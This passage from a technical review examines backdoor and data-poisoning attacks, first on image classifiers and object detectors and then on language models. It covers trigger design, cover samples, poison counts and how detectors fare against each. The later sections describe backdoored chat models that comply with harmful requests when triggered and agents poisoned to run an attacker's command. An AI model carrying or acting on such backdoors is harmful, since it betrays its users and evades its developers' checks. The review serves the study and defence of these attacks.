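The number of targets matters more clearly for detectors that, like Neural Cleanse, look for one class that differs from the rest, because here every class is a target. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect for all-to-all backdoors and for versions with fewer targets. Neural Cleanse found a clear outlier when there was one target class, but it found none when there were several and classified the model as clean. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) suggests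 that SODA, another detector that compares classes, may have the same weakness. The paper's method avoids it by comparing the suspect model with a small set of reference models, but requires the clean training data and the exact training procedure.

Having many targets gives less protection against detectors that examine one image at a time. Wang and colleagues also tested backdoors with two to ten targets, each with its own trigger. They used IBD-PSC, a detector that amplifies some of the network's internal values and flags images whose predicted class stays the same. They then trained the network to unlearn the flagged images. Afterwards, the attack's success rate was below 40% in every case. Wang and colleagues reason that using separate triggers amounts to combining several single-target backdoors, each with the usual weaknesses.

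*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on pairs of images and captions. Its detector had an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.999 against attacks with two targets, and 0.987 against an attack designed for several. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random poisoned sample as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These attacks had far fewer targets than the 1,000 in Schneider and colleagues' experiments, so the detector may not do as well there.

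### Patterns too faint to see

The coded patch covers 3.8% of the image and is visible to anyone who looks at a poisoned photograph. *IU*, a preprint from March 2026, instead uses the class codes to design noise that a viewer is unlikely to notice. It treats each class as a point in a graph and links classes whose codes differ in only a few bits. A graph convolutional network, which passes information along these links, then produces one noise pattern per class. The network is trained to produce patterns that make a public classifier output the target class, with a penalty for patterns that are too visible.

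The peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, measures how visible the pattern is. A higher value means a fainter pattern, and each increase of ten decibels makes the average squared change to the pixels ten times smaller. Schneider and colleagues' blended pattern has a ratio of about 19 decibels. The main setting in *IU* is 30 decibels, which makes the squared change roughly a twelfth as large.

| Poisoning rate | Blended code, ResNet-18 | Faint noise, ResNet-18 | Faint noise, ResNet-50 | Faint noise, vision transformer |
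|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 0.4% | 72.0% | 79.4% | 5.1% |
| 0.39% | 74.9% | 85.8% | 90.7% | 57.7% |
| 0.62% | 92.9% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 75.4% |

The preprint's abstract gives success rates of up to 91.3% at poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, but these two numbers come from different experiments. The 91.3% comes from a test at 0.62%, and the best result on ImageNet-1K at 0.16% is 79.4%. The comparison also favors the new method because it uses only the blended version of the earlier attack. With 0.16% of the data poisoned, the visible patch had already reached 80.1% on the same type of network for which the faint noise reached 72.0%. The new method makes the trigger less visible but has a modestly lower success rate.

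This is still a dirty-label attack, so a person checking the data could notice a photograph of a dog labelled "teapot", however faint the noise is.

The links between classes matter most when the pattern is faint. At 30 decibels and a poisoning rate of 0.62%, the success rate was 91.3% with the links and 15.1% without them. At 26 decibels, where the pattern is easier to see, it was 93.1% with them and 83.9% without. This supports the idea that related classes reinforce one another. A weaker result on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in only ten classes, also supports it. The attack succeeded there 23.3% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.16%, or about eight poisoned images per class. That is four times as many as on ImageNet-1K, but each class has only nine others to reinforce it.

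The noise is trained to fool a public classifier that has no backdoor, so it may work partly as an adversarial example, which needs no poisoning. Testing the same noise on an unpoisoned network of the victim's type would show how much of its effect arises this way. Poisoning clearly contributes, since success rises steeply with the poisoning rate, most steeply on the vision transformer.

The claims about evading defences need the most caution. Three removal methods lowered the success rate by 3.6 to 7.8 percentage points, and two detectors that inspect the finished model classed every backdoored network as clean. IBD-PSC did better at the higher poisoning rates, with an AUROC of 0.75 at 0.39% and 0.65 at 0.62%. At 0.16% its AUROC was 0.27, and the preprint calls the attack undetectable at that rate. But an AUROC that far below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked triggered images as less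 suspicious than clean ones, so a defender who knew to reverse the ranking would get 0.73. All the results for the faint noise come from the group that designed the attack. Its figures for the earlier blended attack exactly match those published by Schneider and colleagues at the three poisoning rates in the table, so they are probably copied and should not count as an independent replication.

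## Triggers that work on one class of input only

A class-specific trigger works only when two conditions hold together: the input carries the trigger, and its true class is one that the attacker has chosen. If S is the set of source classes, t the target class and y the true class of an image x, the attacker wants

F(A(x)) = t if y is in S, and F(A(x)) = y if y is not in S

The clean image x should get its correct label y in either case.

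AFCEA, a defence-electronics association, explains class-specific triggers in plain language in an article on TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors. In its example, a yellow sticky note makes a model classify a stop sign as a yield sign, and the trigger is "the stop sign plus the sticky note". The speaker quoted in the article adds that the same note on a yield sign would probably not have that effect. This is a poor test, because "yield" is the target class, so the model would output "yield" even if the trigger were universal. Putting the note on a speed-limit sign would show whether the trigger also works on signs other than stop signs.

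*Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) calls this kind of attack a partial backdoor and gives the one-source, one-target attack by Gu and colleagues as an example. This classification reflects what the attacker intended, which may differ from what the network learned. When Tang and colleagues poisoned a single source class in the ordinary way, the trigger worked on more than half of all images. Showing that a backdoor is class-specific therefore requires testing the trigger on other classes.

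A partial backdoor uses the same trigger pattern on every image, and *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) uses this to separate partial backdoors from sample-specific ones. The distinction is easy to lose. *T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026), for example, uses "sample-specific" for an attack that works only on chosen "victim" classes, which is class-specific in the sense used here.

### Two numbers instead of one

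Testing a joint condition takes two measurements:

source success rate = (triggered inputs from S that the model labels t) ÷ (triggered inputs from S)

false activation rate = (triggered inputs from other classes that the model labels t) ÷ (triggered inputs from other classes)

The "other classes" should exclude t, since the model is right to label those images t.

A high source success rate is easy to achieve without a low false activation rate, and vice versa. A universal trigger has a source success rate near 100%, and a model with no backdoor has a false activation rate near zero. A single success rate pooled over all triggered images can't distinguish a class-specific trigger from a weak universal one. With ten equally common classes and one source class, a perfect class-specific trigger would succeed on one in nine images outside the target class, or 11%, and a universal trigger that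 usually failed could have the same rate.

General definitions of attack success still tend to give a single rate. *SoK* distinguishes source-specific attacks from the rest, but defines success for all of them as the fraction of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor. The 2020 review by Gao and colleagues does much the same. This rate works for a class-specific trigger if the tester uses only source-class images, but then it doesn't measure the trigger's effect on other classes.

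Testing a trigger only on its source class would barely distinguish two of the models reported by Tang and colleagues, although they learned quite different rules. The first was trained with 1,000 mislabelled images from a single class of traffic sign, 2.5% of its training set. Its trigger worked on 99.7% of images in that class and 63.2% of images across all classes. The second had slightly fewer mislabelled images (2%), plus 1% cover samples. Its trigger worked on 98.0% of images in the source class but only 4.7% of images outside it.

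### Seven source classes and two others

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported both numbers in an early test. The team had designed a detector for universal triggers and wanted to know how well it handled a partial one. They trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10's ten classes, with "horse" as the target. The source classes were airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog and frog, which left only ships and trucks to test for false activation.

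With the trigger, the model classified 98.20% of images from the source classes as "horse", along with 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Pooling the nine classes would have given a rate of about 80%, making the trigger look universal but slightly unreliable.

The network classified only 85.56% of clean images correctly, so it would label some ships and trucks as horses even without a backdoor. But if its errors on clean images were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive about 1.6% of the images, so most of the false activations must come from the trigger. Gao and colleagues conclude that they successfully inserted a partial backdoor, which is fair, although about one ship in five still activated it. Ships and trucks also resemble two of the source classes, airplanes and automobiles, which may have increased the false activations. The test cannot settle this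 because it compared only two classes.

They also doubt that every attacker could or would use such a trigger. The attacker must put it on correctly labelled images from non-source classes as well, which is difficult in federated learning, where many participants train a model jointly and each controls only their own data. They suggest that someone who wants to fool a model on particular inputs might prefer an adversarial example, which requires no access to the training data. But they also point out that a backdoor trigger is much easier to use in the physical world, because the attacker can place a chosen object in the scene.

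A more recent attack fires considerably more often on inputs from classes other than the intended ones. Miah and colleagues attacked spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses instead of continuous values, using triggers that change the timing of a recording but not its spatial content. In the class-specific setting, the attack succeeded on 79% to 84% of triggered inputs from three source classes and also fired on 27% to 41% of those from other classes. The success rate of nearly 100% in the paper's abstract refers to the settings with one or several targets, where the trigger did not have to distinguish between source classes.

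### Mappings in the TrojAI models

The TrojAI test team trained thousands of models, about half of them with backdoors, for other researchers to examine. Its early image models classified pictures of a traffic sign pasted over a street scene, and the trigger was a coloured polygon placed on the sign or in the background. The team used several mappings from source to target:

| Mapping | Trigger | Source class | Target class |
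|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One polygon | 2 | 3 |
| Two one-to-one pairs | First polygon | 2 | 3 |
| | Second polygon | 5 | 1 |
| One-to-two | Red polygon | 2 | 3 |
| | Blue polygon | 2 | 4 |

A one-to-one trigger should have no effect on images from any class other than its source class. To get this behaviour, the team included cover samples from non-source classes in the training data.

One model could contain up to four triggers, each with its own source and target class. Four was a practical limit, because adding triggers increases the risk of unintended misclassifications. The mappings also had to be compatible, since one polygon cannot send class 2 to both class 3 and class 4. Mapping one class to two targets therefore requires two triggers that the network can tell apart. In principle, the same scheme could map one source class to many targets, each with its own trigger.

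In December 2020, TrojAI announced in *Round4 Is Now Live* that models in the programme's fourth round could, for the first time, contain several triggers at once, and that triggers could now be conditional.

### Conditions on place and colour

Some of those conditions concern the trigger's appearance or position. A spatial-conditional trigger works only in one part of the image, such as the lower left of the traffic sign. A spectral-conditional trigger, such as the red polygon mentioned earlier, works only in one colour.

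Requiring a particular colour or position makes the description of a trigger more precise, "a red polygon" instead of "a polygon", and makes the trigger harder to find. A defender who has worked out the right shape will still get no response if the colour or position is wrong. Casper and colleagues instead pasted their patches at random places, which trains the network to respond to the patch wherever it appears.

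The images used to measure the false activation rate have to depend on the trigger's condition. They should include source-class images with the polygon in the wrong place for a spatial trigger, or in the wrong colour for a spectral one. A colour condition probably makes a physical trigger less reliable, because a sticker's apparent colour changes with the light.

### One object or a whole class

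An image classifier gives one label to the whole picture, while an object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box. A trigger can therefore affect the detector's output for one object but not the others.

*object detection feb2023*, which describes a TrojAI test round hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists four kinds of trigger. A misclassification trigger changes a bounding box's label, and an evasion trigger deletes the box. A localization trigger moves the box up, down, left or right by the length of its own side. An injection trigger makes the model draw a box around the trigger. Misclassification and evasion triggers can affect either a single box or every box of one class.

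In one example from the TrojAI programme, a photograph shows several zebras, one with a patch on it. The backdoored model detects all the zebras except that one. TrojAI calls this a local effect. With a global effect, a single trigger in the picture, possibly in the background, changes the model's output for every object of the source class.

This is the programme's third meaning of "global". A trigger with a global effect in this sense can still be class-specific, since it might delete every zebra but no giraffes. *BadDet+* (2026) reports that the first work on backdoors in object detection, Chan and colleagues' *BadDet* (2022), already treated regional and global misclassification as separate attacks.

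A single false activation rate is less informative for an object detector than for a classifier. If the patch is supposed to hide only the zebra that carries it, a tester should keep separate counts of the unmarked zebras that the detector misses and the giraffes that it misses when they carry the patch. The first error means that the patch also hides objects that don't carry it, and the second means that the network has not learned to limit the effect to zebras.

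### What changes inside the network

A class-specific trigger can't dominate an image's representation the way a universal trigger does, because the network has to treat a stop sign with a sticker differently from a yield sign with the same sticker.

A toy calculation shows one way to do this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every sign scores 8 for its own class. If the sticker alone added 10 points to "speed limit", it would work on every sign. Suppose instead that the sticker adds 5 and the features of a stop sign add another 5:

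| Image | Score for its own class | Score for "speed limit" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 8 | 5 | Stop |
| Stop sign with sticker | 8 | 10 | Speed limit |
| Yield sign with sticker | 8 | 5 | Yield |

The backdoor activates only when the sticker and the stop sign appear together. The trigger also contributes half as much to the representation as in the universal case, so the representation depends more on what the sign shows. Real networks may combine the two features in more complicated ways.

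Tang and colleagues looked for this change with the same kind of two-dimensional plot they had used for universal triggers. Without cover samples, the triggered images again lay apart from the normal images of the target class. In a network with a class-specific trigger, the two groups overlapped, at least on the plot.

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) gives two possible reasons why a network's representations of clean and poisoned inputs usually separate. The network may respond so strongly to the trigger that this signal outweighs everything else in the image. Or it may learn to recognise objects and the trigger as two nearly unrelated tasks, and so represent their inputs differently. Restricting the trigger to one class works against both, because the network must still use the rest of the image to determine whether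 the trigger applies.

It is less certain how thoroughly the groups mix, because a two-dimensional plot can hide a gap between them. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with standard data augmentation, in which training also uses slightly altered copies of the images, and still found a notable gap between triggered and clean images. They point out that Tang and colleagues' detector could separate the two groups perfectly with a better statistical analysis. The two studies used different datasets and plotting methods, so augmentation may not explain all of the disagreement. The safer conclusion is that a class condition weakens trigger dominance and makes the groups harder to tell apart by simple clustering, without making them identical.

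### Why pasting the trigger on random images reveals so little

Limiting a trigger to one class makes the backdoor less likely to be discovered by accident. Tang and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that identifies a crooked system administrator as the chief executive when he wears the trigger. If the trigger were a style of glasses that worked on everyone, the system would also misidentify the first colleague to buy a pair, exposing the backdoor.

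A class-specific trigger also defeats an obvious test, which is to paste a suspected pattern on random images and see whether the model gives them all the same label. With a universal trigger, it usually does. Tang and colleagues' class-specific trigger worked on 98.0% of source-class images and 4.7% of others. If the model's 43 classes are equally common, only two or three of 100 random images would belong to the source class. Including false activations, the trigger would move about seven images to the target class, compared with more than 90 for the trigger planted through ten source classes.

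A tester could easily dismiss seven changed labels, because a pasted patch causes some errors in any model, as Gu and colleagues' yellow square did. A careful tester might notice that the model put all seven images in the same class. With only ten test images, though, there is a 79% chance that none would come from the source class.

Sorting the results by true class would expose the trigger, since nearly every image from one class would change its label. This requires clean examples of every class and, most importantly, a pattern to test. A defender without a pattern must search for one, and the class condition makes the search much larger. In a model with 43 classes, a universal trigger has 43 possible targets, while a class-specific trigger has 1,806 possible source-target pairs.

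Many early defences did not search pairs of source and target classes. The 2020 review by Gao and colleagues found that most attacks and countermeasures up to then concerned triggers that work on any class. *Deep Learning Backdoors* cites a warning from the same period that partial backdoors, which work only on certain classes, could evade detectors that assume a trigger works on all of them.

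## How the poisoned training data is balanced

Whether a trigger works on every class or only on chosen ones depends largely on which training images carry it and which labels those images have. An image may or may not show the source class, and it may or may not carry the trigger, which gives four groups. For the stop-sign attack they are:

| | Without the sticker | With the sticker |
|---|---|---|
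| Stop sign | Labelled "stop" | Labelled "speed limit" |
| Any other sign | Correct label | No images |

Ordinary poisoning includes no examples of a yield sign with a sticker, so the training data does not determine how the network should classify one. Cover samples add these missing examples.

### An example with two features

A very small classifier illustrates why the empty cell matters. Suppose it receives only two numbers for each image: s, which is 1 for a stop sign and 0 for a yield sign, and t, which is 1 if the sign has a sticker and 0 if it doesn't. It computes

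score = w₁s + w₂t + b

and answers "speed limit" if the score is positive. Otherwise it gives the sign its own name.

Many values of w₁, w₂ and b would separate the poisoned samples from the others. One standard choice is the boundary with the widest margin, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. By convention, the nearest examples on either side of the boundary score +1 and −1. Their distance from the boundary is then 1/√(w₁² + w₂²), so the smallest weights give the widest margin.

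Without cover samples, a plain stop sign must score −1 or less, and a stop sign with a sticker must score +1 or more. Only the sticker differs between them, so w₂ must be at least 2. The data don't require w₁ to differ from zero, so the classifier with the widest margin has weights (0, 2) and b = −1. A yield sign with a sticker then scores 2 − 1 = +1, so the trigger is universal even though the attacker poisoned only stop signs.

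Adding a cover sample requires a yield sign with a sticker to score −1 or less. A stop sign with a sticker must score at least 2 points more. Only the stop-sign feature can account for this difference, so its weight, w₁, must also be at least 2. The solution becomes (w₁, w₂) = (2, 2) with b = −3.

| Image | Score without cover samples | Score with a cover sample |
|---|---|---|
| Yield sign | −1 | −3 |
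| Stop sign | −1 | −1 |
| Stop sign with sticker | +1 | +1 |
| Yield sign with sticker | +1 | −1 |

The rule with weights (2, 2) also fits the data when there are no cover samples, but its margin is about 0.35, compared with 0.5 for the sticker-only rule. The procedure therefore selects the (2, 2) rule only when a cover sample rules out the sticker-only rule.

The analogy with deep networks is loose. A real network receives pixels and has to learn both features while learning the rule that combines them. If one feature is easier to learn or produces larger values, the network may rely on it regardless of the margins. The example is also all-or-nothing, whereas the trigger that Tang and colleagues planted through a single class worked on about half of all images. One cover sample has the same effect as a thousand on a widest-margin rule, because only the position of the nearest examples matters,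 but the number of cover samples does affect a network.

### Cover samples on traffic signs

Tang and colleagues measured how much the balance matters on their 43 classes of traffic sign. They kept the mislabelled images, all from one source class, at 2% of the training set (about 800 images) and varied the cover samples from 0.1% (about 40 images) to 1% (about 400).

| Cover samples (share of training set) | Misclassified outside the source class | Source class: sent to target | Clean accuracy |
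|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
| 0.2% | 8.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| 0.3% | 7.6% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| 0.4% | 6.0% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.5% | 5.7% | 96.3% | 96.8% |
| 0.6% | 4.8% | 97.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.7% | 4.7% | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| 0.8% | 4.7% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| 0.9% | 4.8% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| 1.0% | 4.7% | 98.0% | 96.5% |

The first 40 or so cover samples had by far the largest effect. With no cover samples and a similar number of mislabelled images from one class, the trigger worked on roughly 60% of images across all classes. Adding one cover sample for every twenty mislabelled images reduced its success rate outside the source class to 12.1%. Another 360 cover samples lowered that rate by only 7.4 points, and nearly all of that drop came before the 0.6% mark.

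The remaining 4.7% may have little to do with the trigger. Tang and colleagues describe these images as "misclassified", which could include images the network assigned to a wrong class other than the target. The same network misclassified 3.5% of clean images. If the 4.7% counts every kind of error, the trigger added only about one percentage point.

Restricting the trigger to the source class barely weakened the attack. The success rate on that class stayed between 96.3% and 98.0%, with no downward trend as the number of cover samples grew, and clean accuracy was about the same as that of a network trained on unpoisoned data.

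The table doesn't show how many classes the cover samples must come from. In the models that Tang and colleagues used to test detectors, the 400 cover samples came from only two classes. A single error rate for all the classes outside the source class can't show whether the trigger affected those two less than the rest.

### One cover sample for each poisoned sample

Casper and colleagues used a simpler rule for their class-specific triggers. Each time they put a trigger on a source-class image and changed its label, they also put the trigger on an image from another class and left its label alone. This gave far more cover samples per poisoned sample than Tang and colleagues' smallest setting, but the cover samples had to represent many more classes. With 1 in 3,000 images poisoned, each trigger had a few hundred cover samples for the 999 classes besides the source class, so most of those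 classes had no cover sample for that trigger.

The rule did not noticeably weaken the patch triggers. The two class-specific patches succeeded on 98.0% and 92.0% of source-class images, and the two universal patches succeeded on 95.8% and 93.3% of images of any class. The class-specific style triggers did somewhat worse than the universal ones, at 96.0% and 82.0% against 98.1% and 100%. Two triggers of each kind are too few to attribute this gap to the balancing, especially as every trigger used a different style. These success rates also don't measure how the class-specific triggers affected images from other classes, which is what the balancing was meant to control.

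The TrojAI test team also took its cover samples from non-source classes. Triggers that depend on colour or position need a different kind of cover sample. For instance, if a network should respond only to a red polygon, the training data must include correctly labelled source-class images with a blue polygon. Triggers with several keys need training examples that contain only some of the keys.

On traffic signs, one cover sample for every twenty poisoned samples removed most unwanted activations, and about six for every twenty gave nearly all of the observed improvement. The one-for-one rule is easy to apply and probably provides more cover samples than a simple patch needs. A dataset with more classes, or a trigger that resembles ordinary image content, could need more, so these experiments don't establish a single correct ratio.

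### Clean samples without the trigger

Images without a trigger also affect the outcome. An attacker who adds poisoned samples to a normal dataset does not need to supply them, because the dataset already contains plenty of correctly labelled stop signs. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when most of these source-class images are missing.

In the two-feature example, suppose the training data contains only stop signs with stickers, labelled "speed limit", and yield signs without stickers, labelled "yield". Stop signs and stickers always occur together, so the widest-margin rule gives them equal weights, (1, 1), with b = −1. A yield sign with a sticker then scores 0 and lies on the boundary. Adding plain stop signs with their correct label puts all the weight on the sticker and raises that score to +1, but adding more plain yield signs has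 no effect.

Clarke and colleagues ran a similar comparison on handwritten digits. They trained a small network on correctly labelled digits of all ten classes. They then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, labelled 7 and marked with a trigger, a white patch in the bottom right corner, and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the trigger. Half the images without the trigger had a similar patch in the bottom left corner, so the network could not succeed by labelling every image with a white patch as a 7. They then added the trigger to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the digits they had never poisoned in training.

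| Extra training images | Patched 5, 6, 8 and 9 classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

Every run used the same poisoned samples and the same number of training steps. Adding correctly labelled images of the source digits made the trigger about six times as likely to work on other digits, while adding clean images of those other digits made it slightly less likely to work on them. The directions of these effects roughly match the toy calculation. The patch almost always made the network classify source digits as 7, with or without the extra images, so testing only on source digits would have missed the change.

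Clean source-class images and cover samples have opposite effects, although both are correctly labeled. Training on clean source-class images makes the network depend more on the trigger, because the source class alone isn't enough for the attacker's label. Training on cover samples makes it depend more on the source class, because the trigger alone isn't enough either.

Clarke and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect in a language model. They told a copy of the model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German. After fine-tuning on these lists, the original model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt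 mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

To explain this, they use ridge regression, a linear method that adds a penalty for large weights. Their version has one feature for the task (continuing a list of numbers) and one for the trigger (the name). The share of the German-speaking behaviour that it predicts on an ordinary question containing the name is

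L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The number q, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, apart from the trigger. The penalty has the same effect as adding imaginary examples that don't show the behaviour, where a is the number containing the task alone and c is the number containing the trigger alone. Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c, because a name is a small part of a prompt. With only poisoned examples, the regression then attributes the behaviour to the task, which an ordinary question doesn't involve.

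With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones give an L of 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term in the denominator from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated to the task, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. This last result matches the experiment, where replacing all the clean lists with general instructions removed the effect.

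The constants are free choices, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72.0% isn't evidence for the formula. The formula also wrongly implies that poisoned examples alone can't raise L above about 0.03, however many there are. A second language model learned the behaviour from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

### Number of poisoned samples or share of the data

Most work on poisoning reports the poisoning rate rather than the number of poisoned samples. The choice matters when datasets differ in size. Tang and colleagues mislabelled 2% of their images and Casper and colleagues about 0.03% per trigger, a sixtyfold difference, but the number of images differed only by a factor of two, at about 800 and 430. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show which quantity matters, but a much larger study of language models was designed to test this.

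In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on different amounts of clean data with the same numbers of poisoned documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They ran each setup three times, producing 72 models in all.

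The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The group measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage to the text. By the end of training, the rise was above 200 for every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The attack worked almost as well on the largest model, even though the poisoning rate was more than 20 times lower. Matching the smallest model's rate would have taken more than 5,000 documents.

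Larger models also differ from smaller ones in how quickly they learn, which could have offset the extra clean data. The models trained on half or twice the usual amount of text control for this by keeping the size fixed, and they gave similar results. A separate experiment also gave similar results. It continued the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

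Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples was also the main influence on success in fine-tuning. They trained a chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the total number of training examples from 1,000 to 100,000. In a related test on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, the language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes. In a curve fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number of poisoned examples grows roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. If the two are proportional, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the requirement by only about a quarter.

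The fine-tuning data also followed a one-for-one rule, but for a different cell of the table. For every harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer, the researchers included a harmful request without the trigger and with a refusal. These refusals correspond to the plain stop signs and teach the model to comply only when the trigger is present. The researchers also tested how precise the trigger was by trying similar but incorrect phrases, and the model usually still refused.

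The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour, the model and the training settings, so the "near-constant" figure of 250 is not a fixed threshold. When Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the number needed for 80% success on GPT-3.5-turbo ranged from 20 to 90. The backdoors changed the models' text only in easily recognised ways, and Anthropic limits the finding in its own summary to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

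The study also did not show that these backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Training directly against it, by pairing German questions with English answers, was much more effective, though a real defender wouldn't usually know which behaviour to train against. About 100 of these pairs reduced the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and a similar procedure brought the rate on the 6.9-billion-parameter model close to zero.

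In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more complex and harmful behaviour would survive later training on clean data. The backdoor made an agent, a model that can operate a computer, run a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to train each model as an agent. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

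When the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, the success rate after all the training was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the success rate was only 10.5% even for the largest model. Success rose with model size although the number of poisoned documents stayed the same, which fits the concern that larger models are no harder to poison.

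The group then reduced the amount of poison for the largest model, using the rare string. The success rate fell from 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 0.8% at 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lowest poisoning rate was still 2,500 documents, ten times the number that had been enough to produce gibberish. This suggests that a complex behaviour needs more poison, at least if it has to survive later training.

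The comparison has several weaknesses. The 2,500 documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens, not far above the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so document counts are not directly comparable. Each of these lower-rate results comes from a single training run, and the run at 0.1% scored nearly twice the three-run average of 10.5%. Most importantly, the amount of training data was fixed, so the number of poisoned documents and their share fell together, and the results don't show which of the two matters for this kind of backdoor.

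Clean data can also change how well the attack works. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment with 30,000 training examples, the backdoor was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and the rate fell to zero when all of them were. The number of poisoned samples is therefore informative only if the training data also contains enough clean examples to separate the trigger from the task. Ordinary web text and Souly and colleagues' matched fine-tuning data probably contain enough.

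### What a defender can see

In a labelled dataset, poisoned samples make the target class larger. Tang and colleagues' traffic-sign classes contain about 900 images on average, so 800 mislabelled images would almost double a typical class. But classes often differ in size for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and a defender may not know how large each class should be. A mixture of two kinds of image within one class is better evidence, and Tang and colleagues built a detector, SCAn, to find such mixtures in the network's representations. Web text isn't divided into classes, and 250 poisoned documents among 260 billion tokens would be easy to miss.

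Cover samples have correct labels, so they pass any check that looks only for wrong ones. They also made the backdoor harder to find in the models that Tang and colleagues used to test detectors. But they spread the trigger over more images and more classes. In each model's training data, one trigger appeared on 800 mislabelled images and 400 cover samples, so the cover samples increased the number of images with the trigger by half.

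A defender who notices such a feature can reconstruct the two-by-two table by collecting all the images with the feature and comparing what each one shows with its label. If nearly all the stop signs with a sticker are labelled "speed limit" while yield signs with a sticker are labelled "yield", the trigger is probably class-specific. If there are no yield signs with a sticker, the defender cannot tell from the data how widely the trigger will work and has to test the model. This method only works if the defender notices the feature, which is difficult if it is faint, varies between images or looks ordinary.

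A drop in accuracy on clean inputs is a weaker clue to poisoning. Casper and colleagues' network lost 2.9 percentage points, but it contained twelve backdoors. A user might not notice even that loss without an honestly trained copy for comparison. Tang and colleagues' models, trained with cover samples, showed no clear loss. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after their initial training, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model.

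The poisoning rate probably matters more for this visible damage than for the success of the backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on text with different shares of corrupted data and measured how much worse they predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

where ε is the share of poisoned data and C and a are fitted constants. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues studied general corruption at higher poisoning rates than most backdoor attacks use, and they did not measure attack success. Still, if a fixed number of documents is enough to plant a backdoor, its share of the data shrinks as datasets grow, and the damage to clean performance should shrink with it.

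Testing a suspicious part of the data separately can also mislead a defender. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on simple tasks, each with an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. They then asked it unrelated questions under the same instruction, and 6.7% of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only 20% of the examples showed cheating and the rest were ordinary answers under a normal instruction, the rate was 15.7% under the passing-grade instruction and 4.5% under the normal one. A supplier's data could therefore look almost harmless in a trial run but produce a stronger backdoor once a developer mixes it with similar clean data. To catch this, the trial has to use the full training mixture, and the test questions have to include the features that distinguish the supplier's data from the rest.

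## Triggers that need several features at once

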